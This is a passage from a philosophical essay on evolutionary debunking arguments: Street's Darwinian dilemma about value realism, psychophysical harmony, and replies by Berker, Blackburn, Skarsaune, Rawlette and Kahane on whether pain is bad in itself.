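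In an experiment the group reported in 2013, rats learned that whenever a certain lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and they came to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that drained salt from their bodies. The next time the lever appeared, the rats hurried over and nibbled it, although they hadn't tasted the salty water since losing salt. A memory of enjoying it can't have drawn them, because they had only ever found it disgusting.

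These experiments are a problem for the simplest form of functionalism. If pleasure were just the state that drives pursuit, it should be impossible for a rat to lick its lips over sugar but not cross the cage for it. A functionalist can respond by expanding pleasure's role to include facial reactions and what an animal learns from a taste. Mørch could say that the starving rats were drawn to the sugar but that the damage kept the attraction from producing movement. That fits her concession that trying may not lead to success, but it makes her view harder to test.

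Berridge's experiments show that selection had to line up at least two brain processes with an animal's needs. In healthy animals the two mostly agree, presumably because an animal that enjoyed food without seeking it, or sought things that did it no good, would have left fewer young. The experiments can't show whether feelings could be inverted throughout an animal's life, because a rat that felt agony when it tasted sugar, and whose agony caused it to lick its lips and eat, would have looked exactly the same.

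### Purpose and luck

If nothing about pain itself guarantees that it drives avoidance, something else may explain why it does. Cutter and Crummett argue that psychophysical harmony is strong evidence for God, because a benevolent God would have a reason to choose laws under which creatures could respond sensibly to their experiences. Crummett told Premier Unbelievable, "maybe he wants us to be able to respond rationally to things".

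The strength of this evidence depends on how unlikely the harmony would have been without a designer. If there was one law with an even chance of going either way, a designer who was certain to choose the right one would make the harmony twice as probable, so the odds in favour of a designer would only double. With ten such independent laws, the odds would rise by a factor of 1,024. Cutter and Crummett's case therefore depends on there being many ways things could have gone wrong, but nobody knows how to count the possible laws or how much weight to give the simple ones.

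Saad adds that if only animals are conscious, harmony is very rare in the universe, which is surprising if somebody made the universe to produce harmony. Suffering that does no good, like that of a gazelle in a lion's jaws, is also evidence against a kind designer.

A purposive explanation could do without a designer if a basic law of nature made experiences tend to cause whatever they give a creature reason to do. Saad thinks such a law would work best if experiences could override the laws of physics, which few philosophers or physicists believe they can. One can also ask why the world has that law rather than one of the many other possible laws.

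Saad argues that harmony is evidence for panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, though he takes no position on whether panpsychism is true. If stones and stars also have experiences, and most of these match nothing that the stones and stars do, then harmony in animals is like one winning ticket in a lottery with millions of players. He admits that this doesn't explain why animals in particular have harmony, but he thinks it makes their harmony less remarkable. A well-known objection is that a lottery winner can't infer that many other people bought tickets, since his own chance was the same however many there were. Saad replies that we know this about lotteries because we know how they work, but we don't know how the laws of experience came about. Even so, his explanation requires believing in a great many extra minds to solve one puzzle.

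The remaining possibility is that the laws happened to go the right way. People who accept this don't have to suppose that stones have feelings or that there is a new kind of law. The luck required was no greater than calling a coin toss correctly if one law settled the matter and could have gone only two ways, but it was enormous if there were very many separate laws. Either way, the luck was in the laws rather than in evolution, because selection would have produced animals that moved away from fire under any laws that gave feelings steady effects.

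The newest work has widened the dispute without settling it. Safizadeh and Mohammadi-Rezaei (2026), in *The Psychophysical Harmony Argument*, try to turn Cutter and Crummett's argument for God from a probable one into a certain one. Comparing probabilities can't achieve this, because even a very large likelihood ratio leaves some room for doubt. Joseph Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, raises a puzzle that comes before the one about pain and avoidance. He asks why the laws linking brain and experience apply to anything in the universe at all. The laws could have attached pain only to a state that no brain ever enters, in which case no animal would ever have felt pain.

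## Why a match between evolved values and objective value looks like a coincidence

Natural selection favoured animals that avoided fire, and it would have done so whether or not being burned is bad in itself. Much the same is true of caring about one's children or resenting a cheat. Value realists believe that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, so they have to say whether selection pushed human attitudes towards what really is good.

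Street argues that no realist can satisfactorily explain the match between evolved values and objective value. If selection had no connection with objective value, most of what people believe about value is probably wrong. If there was a connection, the realist has to say what it was, and Street thinks the only available explanation is bad science. She calls this the Darwinian dilemma.

### Six judgements and their opposites

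Street's first premise is that natural selection has greatly influenced the content of human evaluative attitudes. She lists six judgements that people across many times and cultures accept, then reverses each one.

| Common judgement | Its reverse |
|---|---|
| That something would help you survive is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
| That something would benefit a relative is a reason to do it | It is a reason not to do it |
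| We owe more to our own children than to strangers | We owe more to strangers than to our own children |
| If someone treats you well, you have a reason to treat them well | You have a reason to harm them |
| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward | They deserve dislike and punishment |
| If someone does deliberate harm, you have a reason to shun or punish them | You have a reason to seek them out and reward them |

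Creatures that acted on the reversed judgements would run off cliffs, go looking for predators and attack their own young. They and their values would soon disappear. Street explains the judgements about family by kin selection, in which a gene for helping relatives spreads because relatives often carry copies of it. She explains the last three by reciprocal altruism, in which helping others benefits the helper because they tend to help in return. She says that if people everywhere had held the judgements in the right-hand column, that would have been powerful evidence against her premise.

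Street also points to other primates, such as chimpanzees, which seem to feel drawn to help companions that have groomed them, shared food with them or supported their position in the group. She admits that this claim needs more precise testing.

Street distinguishes basic evaluative tendencies from full judgements, since a chimpanzee presumably has no opinions about what counts as a reason. The basic tendencies are much older. Each is an unreflective pull towards some response, and an animal can feel it without language. A full judgement requires language and the ability to step back and ask whether the response is called for.

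The distinction also solves a problem about inheritance. Selection can act only on heritable differences, and whether a person accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends far more on upbringing than on genes. But Street thinks that for much of evolutionary history, genes explained a good part of the differences in basic tendencies. On her view, selection shaped these tendencies directly and, through them, people's judgements. Street adds that if humans had evolved to be more like bonobos, they would have felt that all kinds of situations called for sex with all kinds of partners, and their considered views about sex would presumably have differed too.

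### How much selection explains

Street calls her evolutionary claims speculations and says her argument depends on their being roughly right. She is sceptical about the details but thinks the outline is fairly secure.

The two lists support that outline less than they seem to. A society that punished helpfulness and neglected its children would soon collapse, even if its members had learned those values entirely from their parents. So cultural selection could remove the reversed judgements much as natural selection could. The lists are good evidence that human values are not a random sample of the possible ones, but they don't show whether people inherit those values or are taught them. The chimpanzees are more useful for that question, because they weren't taught human morals.

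Attributing human values to culture instead of selection wouldn't solve the realist's problem. Street says that any causal influence on those values would create a similar dilemma if it was large enough and its best explanation did not involve independent value.

A more promising reply is that natural selection hasn't influenced every judgement. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* divides evolutionary debunking arguments into a causal premise, that natural selection explains a given moral belief, and an epistemic premise, that natural selection is "off-track" with respect to moral truth. The causal premise has to hold for each belief the argument is meant to undermine. In *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, Berker (2014) reports that several realists, including Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, have argued that it fails for some judgements.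 Concern for strangers on another continent is a plausible example, since it is hard to see how such concern would have helped anyone's ancestors. Street could answer that people arrived at it by reflecting on values that did evolve, but whether that answer works depends on what reflection can do.

### If selection had nothing to do with value

Suppose first that the realist denies any connection between evolution's influence on our values and objective value. Street compares this position to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck.

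How much luck a match would take depends on how many other values evolution could have produced. If the only alternative to each of the six judgements were its reverse, a process not aimed at the truth would get three right on average, and all six one time in 64. That would be a poor record, but it wouldn't make most human values wrong. Street's argument needs more alternatives than that, and she says there are a great many. It is logically possible to judge that plants are more valuable than people, or that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. If every question about value had a hundred equally likely answers, the process would be right one time in a hundred. Nobody knows how to count the possible answers, so no exact figure means much, but it is hard to find a way of counting that would reassure the realist.

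Berker points out that this half of the argument shows at most that if realism is true and selection had no connection with value, people know very little about what is valuable. That doesn't refute realism. Street dismisses the conclusion as implausible without arguing against it, so her dilemma leaves a choice between antirealism and scepticism. A realist could accept scepticism, but she would have to say that she has no idea whether it is wrong to torture a child, which few realists want to say.

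### Whether reflection can correct the course

Reasoning may correct for the influence of natural selection on human values. People have argued about values for thousands of years and have given up some that once seemed obvious, so their values may now be closer to the truth than the ones selection gave them.

Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but she denies that it offers an independent check on them. A man who doubts his contempt for foreigners because he cares about fairness is judging one evolved value by another. If most of his starting values were wrong, he is using mistaken values to test other mistaken values. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

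A small calculation shows when Street is right. Suppose a person settles yes-or-no moral questions by consulting three independent intuitions and going with the majority. If each intuition is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. Combining intuitions therefore helps only if each is right more than half the time. Street's reply works against a realist who has conceded that selection had no connection with value, but it doesn't show that reflection is useless in general. If a realist could show that selection had left people even slightly better than chance, reflection might correct many of the remaining errors.

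Reflection also uses logic and ordinary facts, and we would expect selection to have made people fairly competent with both. The man can use them to discover that his contempt conflicts with his belief in fairness, or that foreigners are not as he imagined. But he can't use them to work out which of two conflicting values to give up.

A realist might suggest that the ability to recognise value is a by-product of general intelligence, like the ability to do astrophysics, which people have even though it didn't help their ancestors survive. Street answers that astrophysics extends older abilities for dealing with physical objects, so the realist needs an older ability that dealt with value. She thinks such a specialised ability could no more have appeared by accident than a fully developed eye could.

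The comparison with the eye assumes that recognising value requires something like a special sense. Berker suggests that some judgements, particularly about what makes a thing good or bad, might come instead from a general ability to work out what depends on what. This is a reasonable suggestion that would explain how people infer one value from another, but it does less to explain where their first values came from.

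### If selection favoured true values

The realist can instead say that selection did push people towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that just as cheetahs were selected for speed and giraffes for long necks, humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons. Street calls this the tracking account. On this view, people believe they should look after their children because it is true that they should, and because ancestors who grasped such truths left more descendants.

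That is a claim about how evolution went, so it has to be judged against other scientific explanations. Street offers a rival explanation, the adaptive link account. A reflex links a hot surface to a withdrawn hand, and a Venus flytrap links an insect landing to a leaf closing. Street says that a value judgement also links circumstances to responses, but more flexibly. Ancestors who judged that they should look after their children tended to do so, and therefore left more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true.

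She thinks her account is better partly because it is simpler, since it doesn't need independent values. It also explains more clearly why the judgements were useful. An animal benefits from noticing a fire in front of it because the fire could burn it. But not every truth is useful to notice, and most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves. If facts about value cause nothing, as non-naturalists believe, they can't harm an animal as a fire can, and it is unclear why noticing them would have helped.

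Finally, the adaptive link account explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Street argues that this tendency evolved because it directed help towards relatives and those likely to return it. Defenders of the tracking account would have to say that outsiders deserve worse treatment, which many people now reject. They can also say little about why nobody evolved to admire infanticide or scream at purple things, except that those would have been mistakes.

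A naturalist, who thinks that facts about value are natural facts, seems to have an easier time explaining the match. If what is good for a person simply is her health, then noticing what was good would obviously have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Street replies that the problem returns when the naturalist decides which natural facts are facts about value. To decide that the good is health rather than, say, the number of enemies a person has killed, the naturalist has to rely on her existing values, which selection shaped. It is even harder to see how our ancestors would have benefited from identifying the good correctly in this sense. The naturalist could say that the good is health because health is what people care about, but on Street's definition that would make her an antirealist.

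A realist might instead argue that moral knowledge influenced human evolution. Perhaps early humans worked out what was right and enforced it, so that people who couldn't keep to the rules had fewer children. Selection could work this way, but rules that merely served the group's interests would have had the same effect. The proposal also assumes that early humans could already tell what was right, which is the ability it was supposed to explain.

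The adaptive link account also has gaps. Berker asks why selection produced judgements at all when urges alone might have taken fewer resources. Street suggests that judgements adapt to new circumstances better than reflexes do. Berker also notes that some judgements have no obvious effect on motivation, such as the judgement that a person is allowed, but not required, to do something. In his seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), he adds that even when a judgement does motivate, its effect could be extremely small. A complete explanation will probably be more complicated than Street's, but none of these points makes the tracking account more plausible.

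Berker's more serious objection is that Street uses "tracking" in two senses. In the narrow sense, true judgements helped our ancestors reproduce because they were true. In the broad sense, selection tended to push judgements towards the truth for whatever reason. Her scientific criticisms apply to the narrow claim, but a realist who thinks there was a connection between selection and the truth needs to accept only the broad one. Third-factor explanations try to supply this connection by linking evolved beliefs and independent value through something else, such as survival. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking relation are flawed.

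### The antirealist's explanation

Antirealists also connect selection and value, but in the opposite direction. They think selection did much to shape people's evaluative attitudes, and that what is valuable depends on those attitudes.

Street illustrates this with constructivism, a form of antirealism on which a value judgement is true for a person if it survives scrutiny by her other value judgements. Nearly everyone thinks breaking a bone is bad, largely because of selection. The judgement survives scrutiny, so on this view breaking a bone is bad for them, and it is no coincidence that selection led them to a true judgement. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," Street writes. Living things began to value because those that valued certain things tended to survive.

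On the antirealist's explanation, the match is not a coincidence, by the same test that distinguished the two clocks set by radio from the pair in which one had stopped. If humans had evolved to be more like bonobos, their attitudes would have been different, and so would what was valuable for them. On the realist's view, value is independent of human attitudes, so changing those attitudes would not change it.

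Street argues against realism because it creates a coincidence that antirealism avoids. Yudkowsky's claim that people who marvel at human values are marvelling at those values agreeing with themselves may sound similar, but he is trying to explain away a feeling of surprise.

One objection to antirealism concerns a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun and whose other values give him no reason to stop. Constructivism, a form of antirealism, seems to imply that he has conclusive reason to torture them. Street argues in one article that this is less counterintuitive than it looks. Still, many people will be more confident that Caligula has no good reason to torture anyone than they are of any step in the Darwinian dilemma, and they may reasonably take the implication as evidence against antirealism. Realists also often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever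 anyone thinks of it, and Street responds to that case with a separate argument.

### A similar puzzle for antirealists

Berker argues that antirealists face much the same puzzle as realists. On Street's view, most of a woman's judgements about what she has reason to do are true, because her own attitudes make them true. But she also makes judgements about other people's reasons. If she thinks her brother has a reason to see a dentist, whether she is right depends on his attitudes rather than hers. So the antirealist also has to explain why her evolved judgements should match something independent of her.

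She might say that selection gave people similar attitudes because they share an ancestry. Berker thinks this is hard to reconcile with how persistently people disagree about values. Shared ancestry also can't explain how anyone could be right about creatures with a different evolutionary history.

A better answer is that she can find out. If she knows that people have reason to pursue what they care about most deeply, and that her brother cares about keeping his teeth, she can work out that he has a reason to go to the dentist. Berker replies that a realist can reason in the same way. If the sister knew that health was good for people independently of their attitudes, she could learn by ordinary observation that going would be good for her brother. Both sides need a principle that connects value with observable facts, and both have to explain how they know their principle is true.

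Street foresaw a challenge of this kind. She answers that antirealists don't have to rely on human values to reach their view, because an alien with entirely different values could follow the same arguments to the same conclusion. Berker objects that an alien would not have to accept antirealism if it were more certain that Caligula has no reason to torture people than of any other claim about reasons.

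Working out the details of constructivism also requires value judgements. In one of Street's examples, Beth thinks she should eat a bowl of chili and that she should live a long life. She has a serious peanut allergy, and the chili contains peanuts, though she doesn't know it. Street says that the more deeply held judgement determines what Beth has reason to do, and that depth depends on how strongly she holds a judgement and how central it is to her other values. Two constructivists might combine strength and centrality differently without either misunderstanding the word "reason". Their disagreement would be about what Beth has reason to do, and they would have to settle it with judgements that selection influenced.

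Berker is right that antirealists can't establish their principle without relying on evolved judgements. But the two principles would still differ in how much they explain if true. The antirealist's principle would produce a match under almost any evolutionary history, whereas the principle that health is good would produce one only if creatures came to care about health. The realist would still have to explain why creatures evolved to care about the right thing. This gives antirealism some advantage as an explanation, but doesn't prove it true.

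Berker thinks the deepest problem here has little to do with evolution, because nobody can show that their most basic ways of forming beliefs are reliable without using them. Even if all the evidence for evolution turned out to be a hoax, people could still check their values only against other values, just as they can check their senses only by using their senses.

Street thinks evolution gives us less reason to doubt our senses than our values. Animals that failed to detect fires and predators tended to die, so selection should have left the survivors' descendants with fairly reliable senses. Berker compares this argument to a history book of unknown origin that says, halfway through, that people checked all such books and destroyed the unreliable ones. A reader who doubted the book should not trust it more because of that passage.

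Comparing evolved values to the ability to detect fires is fair if the reader doubts everything, but most people who worry about evolved values already trust their senses and the science that rests on them. According to that science, detecting fires helped our ancestors only because there were fires, whereas caring for children would have helped them reproduce whether or not it was independently good. Someone who accepts the science therefore has a reason to worry about realism about value that doesn't apply to beliefs about fires.

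### Blackburn's answer from within

The philosopher Simon Blackburn has tried to keep much of what realists say without accepting the facts they believe in. On his quasi-realist view, a person who calls cruelty wrong is expressing an attitude towards it rather than reporting a special kind of fact. Yet Blackburn thinks she can still properly say that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone enjoyed it.

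Street set quasi-realism aside in her 2006 paper but later argued that it faces the same dilemma. If quasi-realists say that some things are wrong whatever people think, they too should explain whether selection pushed people towards such truths.

Blackburn replies that this misunderstands what people mean. A woman might say that kicking dogs for fun would be wrong even if everybody approved of it. She is imagining that world and judging it by the attitudes she has now. A tougher person might say that it would be fine even if everybody disapproved. Both believe that opinion doesn't settle the question, but neither is committed to a standard beyond all human attitudes that human values might have missed completely.

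He therefore assesses evolved values one at a time, using the values he already holds. He is confident that happiness is better than misery and that sympathy is good. Since selection and culture led him to value both, they led him to the truth in those cases. He regards other human tendencies as regrettable. He doesn't think there is a further question about whether human values as a whole fail to match value itself.

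Blackburn agrees with Street about non-naturalists, who hold that facts about value lie outside the causal order. He thinks that, for all they know, human sentiments have nothing to do with those facts. But he argues that Street's dilemma would also defeat her own constructivism, because constructivists too allow that a whole group can be mistaken about what is wrong.

If Blackburn is right about what people mean, he escapes the dilemma, but creatures with different values could give the same answer. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, a male who approved of killing his rivals' young could say that selection had led him to the truth about such killing. He and Blackburn would each call the other wrong. Blackburn can accept this, since he never claimed to judge from a neutral position. However, he rejects the question of whether human values match anything beyond human approval instead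 of answering it.

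## Whether pleasure and pain are a special case

A realist who finds Street's argument troubling may still feel sure that pain is bad. A burn seems bad for the person who has it, whatever anyone thinks about value. So the realist may hope that people learned at least one truth about value just by feeling pain. On this view, selection made injuries hurt, pain is bad by its nature, and in learning to avoid pain our ancestors learned to avoid something bad.

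Street regards physical pain as one of the strongest temptations towards realism. She discusses only whether a person's own pain gives that person a reason to avoid or stop it. That reason may be outweighed, as when the pain of having a tooth drilled counts against going to the dentist but going is still better overall. She thinks that if realism fails here, it will also fail for the more ambitious claim that everyone has a reason to stop anyone's pain.

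### Street's dilemma about pain

Street suggests that a sensation can't be a pain if the creature that has it doesn't mind it at all. She defines pain as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes to count in favour of doing whatever would avoid, lessen or stop it. An animal needs no language for this, because feeling a push to get away is enough. The word "pain" refers to the sensation, but the creature's reaction is part of what makes it a pain, just as Romeo is Juliet's beloved only because Juliet loves him. The definition gives only a necessary condition, since people also recoil from the smell of rotten eggs, which isn't a pain. Street argues that realists face a problem whether they accept or reject this condition.

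If he rejects it, he has to allow that someone could be in pain and enjoy it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes medication and stops minding the sensation. A miracle drug then makes him like it, much as people like a massage. If the sensation is bad however the patient feels about it, he still has a reason to stop it and is mistaken to welcome it. Street finds this hard to believe. The patient should let his leg heal because he needs to walk, but losing a sensation he has come to enjoy seems to be a small drawback of healing.

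A realist might insist that the patient is mistaken, but then the coincidence still needs explaining. If creatures could enjoy the sensations that come with burns and fractures, why do nearly all of them hate those sensations? Evolution explains this easily, since an animal that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. That explanation works whether or not the sensations are bad in themselves. The realist therefore has to explain why selection made animals dislike the same sensations that are bad in themselves.

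If he accepts Street's condition, no creature can be in pain without being against it, which removes that coincidence. But the sensation is then bad at least partly because of the creature's reaction, which Street counts as an evaluative attitude. So the badness of pain depends on an attitude, as antirealists believe all value does. She thinks a parallel argument works for pleasure.

Street thinks that pain itself nearly always gives the sufferer a reason to end it. She disagrees with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who holds that pain is only the perception of some other reason, such as a reason to look after an injury.

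### Patients who no longer mind their pain

Some patients who have been in terrible pain report that after certain drugs or operations they still feel the same sensation but it no longer bothers them. Street uses these reports, which she takes from a 1989 article by the philosopher R. J. Hall, to show that the sensation and the reaction to it are distinct.

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette defends a form of realism, but she agrees that the experience of pain normally has at least two parts, a sensation and a feeling of badness. She writes that the sensation occurs without the feeling of badness in some people who take opiates such as morphine, have had a lobotomy, or have particular brain injuries. She cites research including a 1962 report on brain surgery for pain and a 1985 study of morphine.

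Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, discusses people with pain asymbolia, who feel pain but seem indifferent to it. Bartle argues that what they feel is pain rather than some other sensation, since most of them used to dislike pain as other people do and so know what it feels like.

This evidence rests largely on what patients say. If a woman says her pain is the same an hour after taking morphine, she is comparing it with a memory, and the drug may have dulled the sensation as well as her distress. The patients are also indifferent to their pain but don't enjoy it, and Street's patient with the miracle drug is imaginary.

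Some cases from ordinary life are closer to enjoyment. The philosopher Gwen Bradford gives the examples of very spicy food, deep massage and jumping into a freezing lake. Bartle adds the burning in a cyclist's legs, which he enjoys on a flat road. As the hill gets steeper he stops enjoying it, then minds it, and finally finds it excruciating. Bartle thinks only the intensity of the sensation has changed, and that it would be arbitrary to pick a point where it became pain. Someone could reply that on the flat road he feels both pain and pleasure, with slightly more pleasure. That reply is harder to apply to people with asymbolia, who don't seem to get any pleasure that would make up for the pain.

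Together, the cases make it plausible that a sensation is bad for someone only if they dislike it. But they don't show that disliking a sensation is the kind of attitude realists had in mind when they claimed that value doesn't depend on our attitudes.

### Whether disliking is a judgement

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues that it isn't, and that Street has misdescribed her opponents. He finds four different mental states in her discussion of pain. A person may dislike a sensation, feel a push to escape it, believe she has a reason to escape it, or believe it is bad. A baby with a burn can dislike the sensation without having any beliefs about reasons or value.

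Skarsaune thinks Street's dilemma works only because she switches between disliking a sensation and believing it is bad. If a realist rejects her definition of pain, she has him say that people need not dislike pain, which sounds absurd. If he accepts it, she has him admit that anyone in pain takes the sensation to be bad, which sounds like a judgement about value. But if "taking it to be bad" means believing it is bad, pain doesn't require it, because animals without concepts can suffer. If it means only disliking the sensation, realists can agree that pain requires it, because they never said that value was independent of what people like and dislike.

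He supports this with examples. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes pain as a sensory experience to which people are involuntarily averse, and he still treats its badness as a standard case of objective value. Parfit, writing after Street's paper appeared, says that disliking certain sensations is what makes them painful or unpleasant. Skarsaune suggests that realism is better understood as the view that facts about value don't depend on people's beliefs and judgements. On that definition, a man in agony who sincerely declares that his agony isn't bad is wrong.

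Bartle explains that Parfit distinguished disliking from wanting. A woman who steps on a mousetrap dislikes the feeling before she has time to form a desire about it. A week later she may still hate the memory, but she no longer dislikes the pain in this immediate sense. Bartle therefore proposes that what is bad is the experience of aversion to one's pain while it lasts. A realist who accepts this can say that Street's patient has nothing to regret while he enjoys the sensation in his leg, but that his state would be bad if the drug wore off and he began to scream, even if he had persuaded himself that nothing is bad.

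The dispute is partly about definitions. Street said at the start that she would count unreflective reactions as evaluative attitudes, and by her definition Parfit and Nagel are not realists about pain. But changing the definition doesn't answer her whole objection. Parfit can say that dislike makes a sensation a pain, and that selection determined what people dislike. But he also believes that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, and that this principle doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes. The realist still has to explain how people came to believe that principle.

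### If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad

Skarsaune asks what follows if, with rare exceptions, pleasures are good and pains are bad for whoever has them, and what follows if that is false. He takes no position on whether selection was connected with value.

If pleasure is usually good, there is a connection between natural selection and the truth of our value judgements. Selection led our ancestors to pursue nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and social standing largely by making these things pleasant, and people then came to judge them good. What people enjoy will tend to be good for them, at least because they enjoy it, so these judgements will tend to be true.

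Street claimed that a realist who believes in a connection between selection and true values must say that selection favoured people who could detect values that already existed. Skarsaune's account doesn't require that ability. On this account, the taste of peaches wasn't good until some animal enjoyed it. Selection made peaches pleasant, which made eating them good, and it also led people to think that eating them was good. A species that evolved to enjoy lying in cold mud would think that doing so was good, and it would be right about itself. Changing what a species enjoys would therefore change both what is good for it and what it thinks is good.

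Skarsaune calls this a "pre-established harmony", taking the phrase from the philosopher David Enoch. Leibniz originally used it for the third way his two clocks could agree.

Selection may also have influenced values by means other than pleasure and pain. Skarsaune considers Street's examples of returning good for good and ill for ill, admiring altruists, and treating outsiders worse. He thinks people hold these values less firmly. Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, Nietzsche and some of his followers reject admiring altruism, and many people now reject contempt for outsiders. By contrast, hardly anyone can avoid thinking that it is bad to starve or break a leg. Even Buddhists and Christian ascetics who warn against pleasure seem, in Skarsaune's view, to object to its effects, such as binding people to a life of suffering.

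He admits that this part of his case is less conclusive. It is also unclear how much of morality the harmony covers. A father's delight in his daughter's happiness may be good for him, but this doesn't show that he owes more to her than to a stranger's child. That is one of the judgements Street lists, and people don't find it easy to give up either.

If pleasure is not usually good, or pain is not usually bad, then a great many ordinary beliefs are false. People would be wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, that a root canal is better with an anaesthetic, or that army cooks have a reason to make the food taste good. Much of what people believe about torture would be wrong too, because if pain isn't bad for the person who suffers it, it is hard to see how it could give other people a reason to relieve it.

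Street thinks it counts against realism if realism implies that most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false. Skarsaune replies that if people are wrong about pleasure and pain, many or most of their evaluative beliefs are false, and would be whatever the history of our species. "It is not an objection to a map that it fits the terrain," he writes. If, on the other hand, people are right about pleasure and pain, selection has not led them hopelessly astray. He concludes that in both cases the Darwinian dilemma gives the realist no new reason to abandon her view.

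This is a good defence against the charge that realism leads to absurd conclusions, but it is much less help to someone who begins to doubt that pain is bad after reading about evolution. She is like a walker who learns that the maker of her compass never tested it. It is true that she is heading north if the compass works, and that if it doesn't, she would be lost even if she had never heard about the maker, but she still doesn't know which way she is walking.

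The clock comparison also gives a different result for the principle that pleasure is good than it does for peaches. A realist believes this principle is an independent fact. If pleasure had in fact been worthless, selection would presumably have produced the same animals, and people would still have thought pleasure good. So the harmony explains why people are right about peaches if they are right about pleasure, but not why they are right about pleasure. The remaining coincidence is still smaller than the one Street described, because it concerns one general principle instead of many separate judgements.

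### Whether people can observe that pain is bad

If people could observe that pain is bad, they wouldn't have needed luck to arrive at that principle. Rawlette, who studied under both Nagel and Street, argues that they observe it all the time. She is a hedonist, meaning she thinks only pleasant experiences are good in themselves and only unpleasant ones are bad in themselves. She calls her version of hedonism analytic because she thinks pleasant experiences are good in themselves by definition.

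Rawlette asks the reader to imagine a scientist listing all the qualities of human experience. Besides the colours, sounds and smells, he finds two qualities that he can describe only as good, or positive, and bad, or negative. Rawlette thinks that people get their idea of something's being good in itself from the first quality, and that nobody could have the idea without having felt it. If so, any process that produces creatures with pleasures and pains also gives them direct experience of value, whatever else it makes them seek.

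G. E. Moore's open question argument (1903) is the standard objection to definitions of this kind. "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. A person who says that some pleasures aren't good may mean that they have bad effects or reveal a bad character. On her view, even a torturer's pleasure is good in itself, though the harm from his disposition to enjoy torture far outweighs that good. If somebody said that pleasant feelings were in themselves bad in every way, we would wonder whether he knew what "pleasant" meant.

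Moore may not need such an extreme example. A person could say that pleasure is in itself neither good nor bad without obviously misunderstanding any word. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, thinks that people can intelligibly deny even that pain is bad. He adds that a linguistic convention could not give pain its horrid badness or take it away.

Rawlette also disagrees with Street about what patients lose when they stop minding their pain. She thinks they lose a feeling of badness, not merely a tendency to avoid the sensation. In support, she points out that people sometimes pull away from a harmful stimulus by reflex without feeling pain, and that newborn babies seem to feel pain although they can't plan to escape it.

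Rawlette's evidence includes the work of Paul Brand, a doctor who treated people with leprosy. The disease had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet, so they injured themselves without noticing. Brand's team made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned the wearers when they were doing something harmful. The patients understood the warnings but often carried on. The team then built a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and the patients switched it off. Rawlette concludes that a warning protects people only if they feel it and it motivates them, and that the mind achieves this by representing danger with an experience that is itself bad.

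Brand's experience is good evidence that information alone doesn't protect people as pain does. But Street could accept this, since on her definition a pain always pushes the sufferer to end it. The patients' behaviour would be the same whether pain was bad in itself or merely very hard to ignore. Street and Rawlette would disagree more clearly about the imaginary woman who feels agony when she bites into a peach and therefore takes another bite. Rawlette's view implies that the agony is bad for her, while on Street's definition a sensation that makes her take another bite isn't a pain.

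Kahane raises a more general doubt about introspection. A man with toothache knows that he is in pain and what the pain is like. He also finds himself believing that it is bad. Selection would give people a strong tendency to form that belief, so he can't easily tell whether he is observing the badness or only finding the belief irresistible. Rawlette would answer that the badness is just the feeling, which nobody doubts he can observe. Her answer works if her definition of badness is correct, but introspection can't establish that definition.

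Even if a person can observe that her own pain is bad, she can't observe anybody else's pain. Rawlette gives three reasons for thinking that other people's pain matters just as much. It seems to her that anyone who could relieve her own pain should do so. The feeling of badness doesn't refer to a particular person who must act. And she thinks that a person is only a series of connected experiences, desires and beliefs, so no deep fact could make a pain matter only to the person who has it. But others may not share her impression that anyone who can help should, and a theory of what a person is goes well beyond what she can observe in her own pain.

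### Whether evolution favours hedonism

Some philosophers have tried to use evolution to choose between moral theories. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it equally rational for each person to pursue their own good and to pursue everyone's good impartially, and he could find no way to decide between these principles. In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that evolution gives us a reason to prefer the impartial principle. According to Kahane, they claim that selection can explain why people favour themselves and those close to them, but not why anyone would believe that one individual's good matters no more than another's. They attribute this belief to reason, and conclude that evolution undermines the rivals of utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, whoever enjoys it.

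Kahane grants these claims for the sake of argument but replies that they also threaten utilitarianism. The impartial principle requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. Utilitarians such as Singer add that suffering is bad and happiness good. Yet no evaluative belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits that belief. People would then know that they should count everyone's good equally, but not what is good for anyone.

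An explanation of partiality by selection must also explain the belief about pain. A tendency to put its own good first would affect an animal's behaviour only if the animal also had some sense of what was good for it, such as food and freedom from pain. Selection must therefore have favoured the tendency and that sense together.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed this difficulty and answered that if evolution can debunk every theory of well-being, then none has the advantage of being the only one left standing, and the reasons for choosing between them are the same as before. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because they were brainwashed, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great at all, rather than go back to their disagreement.

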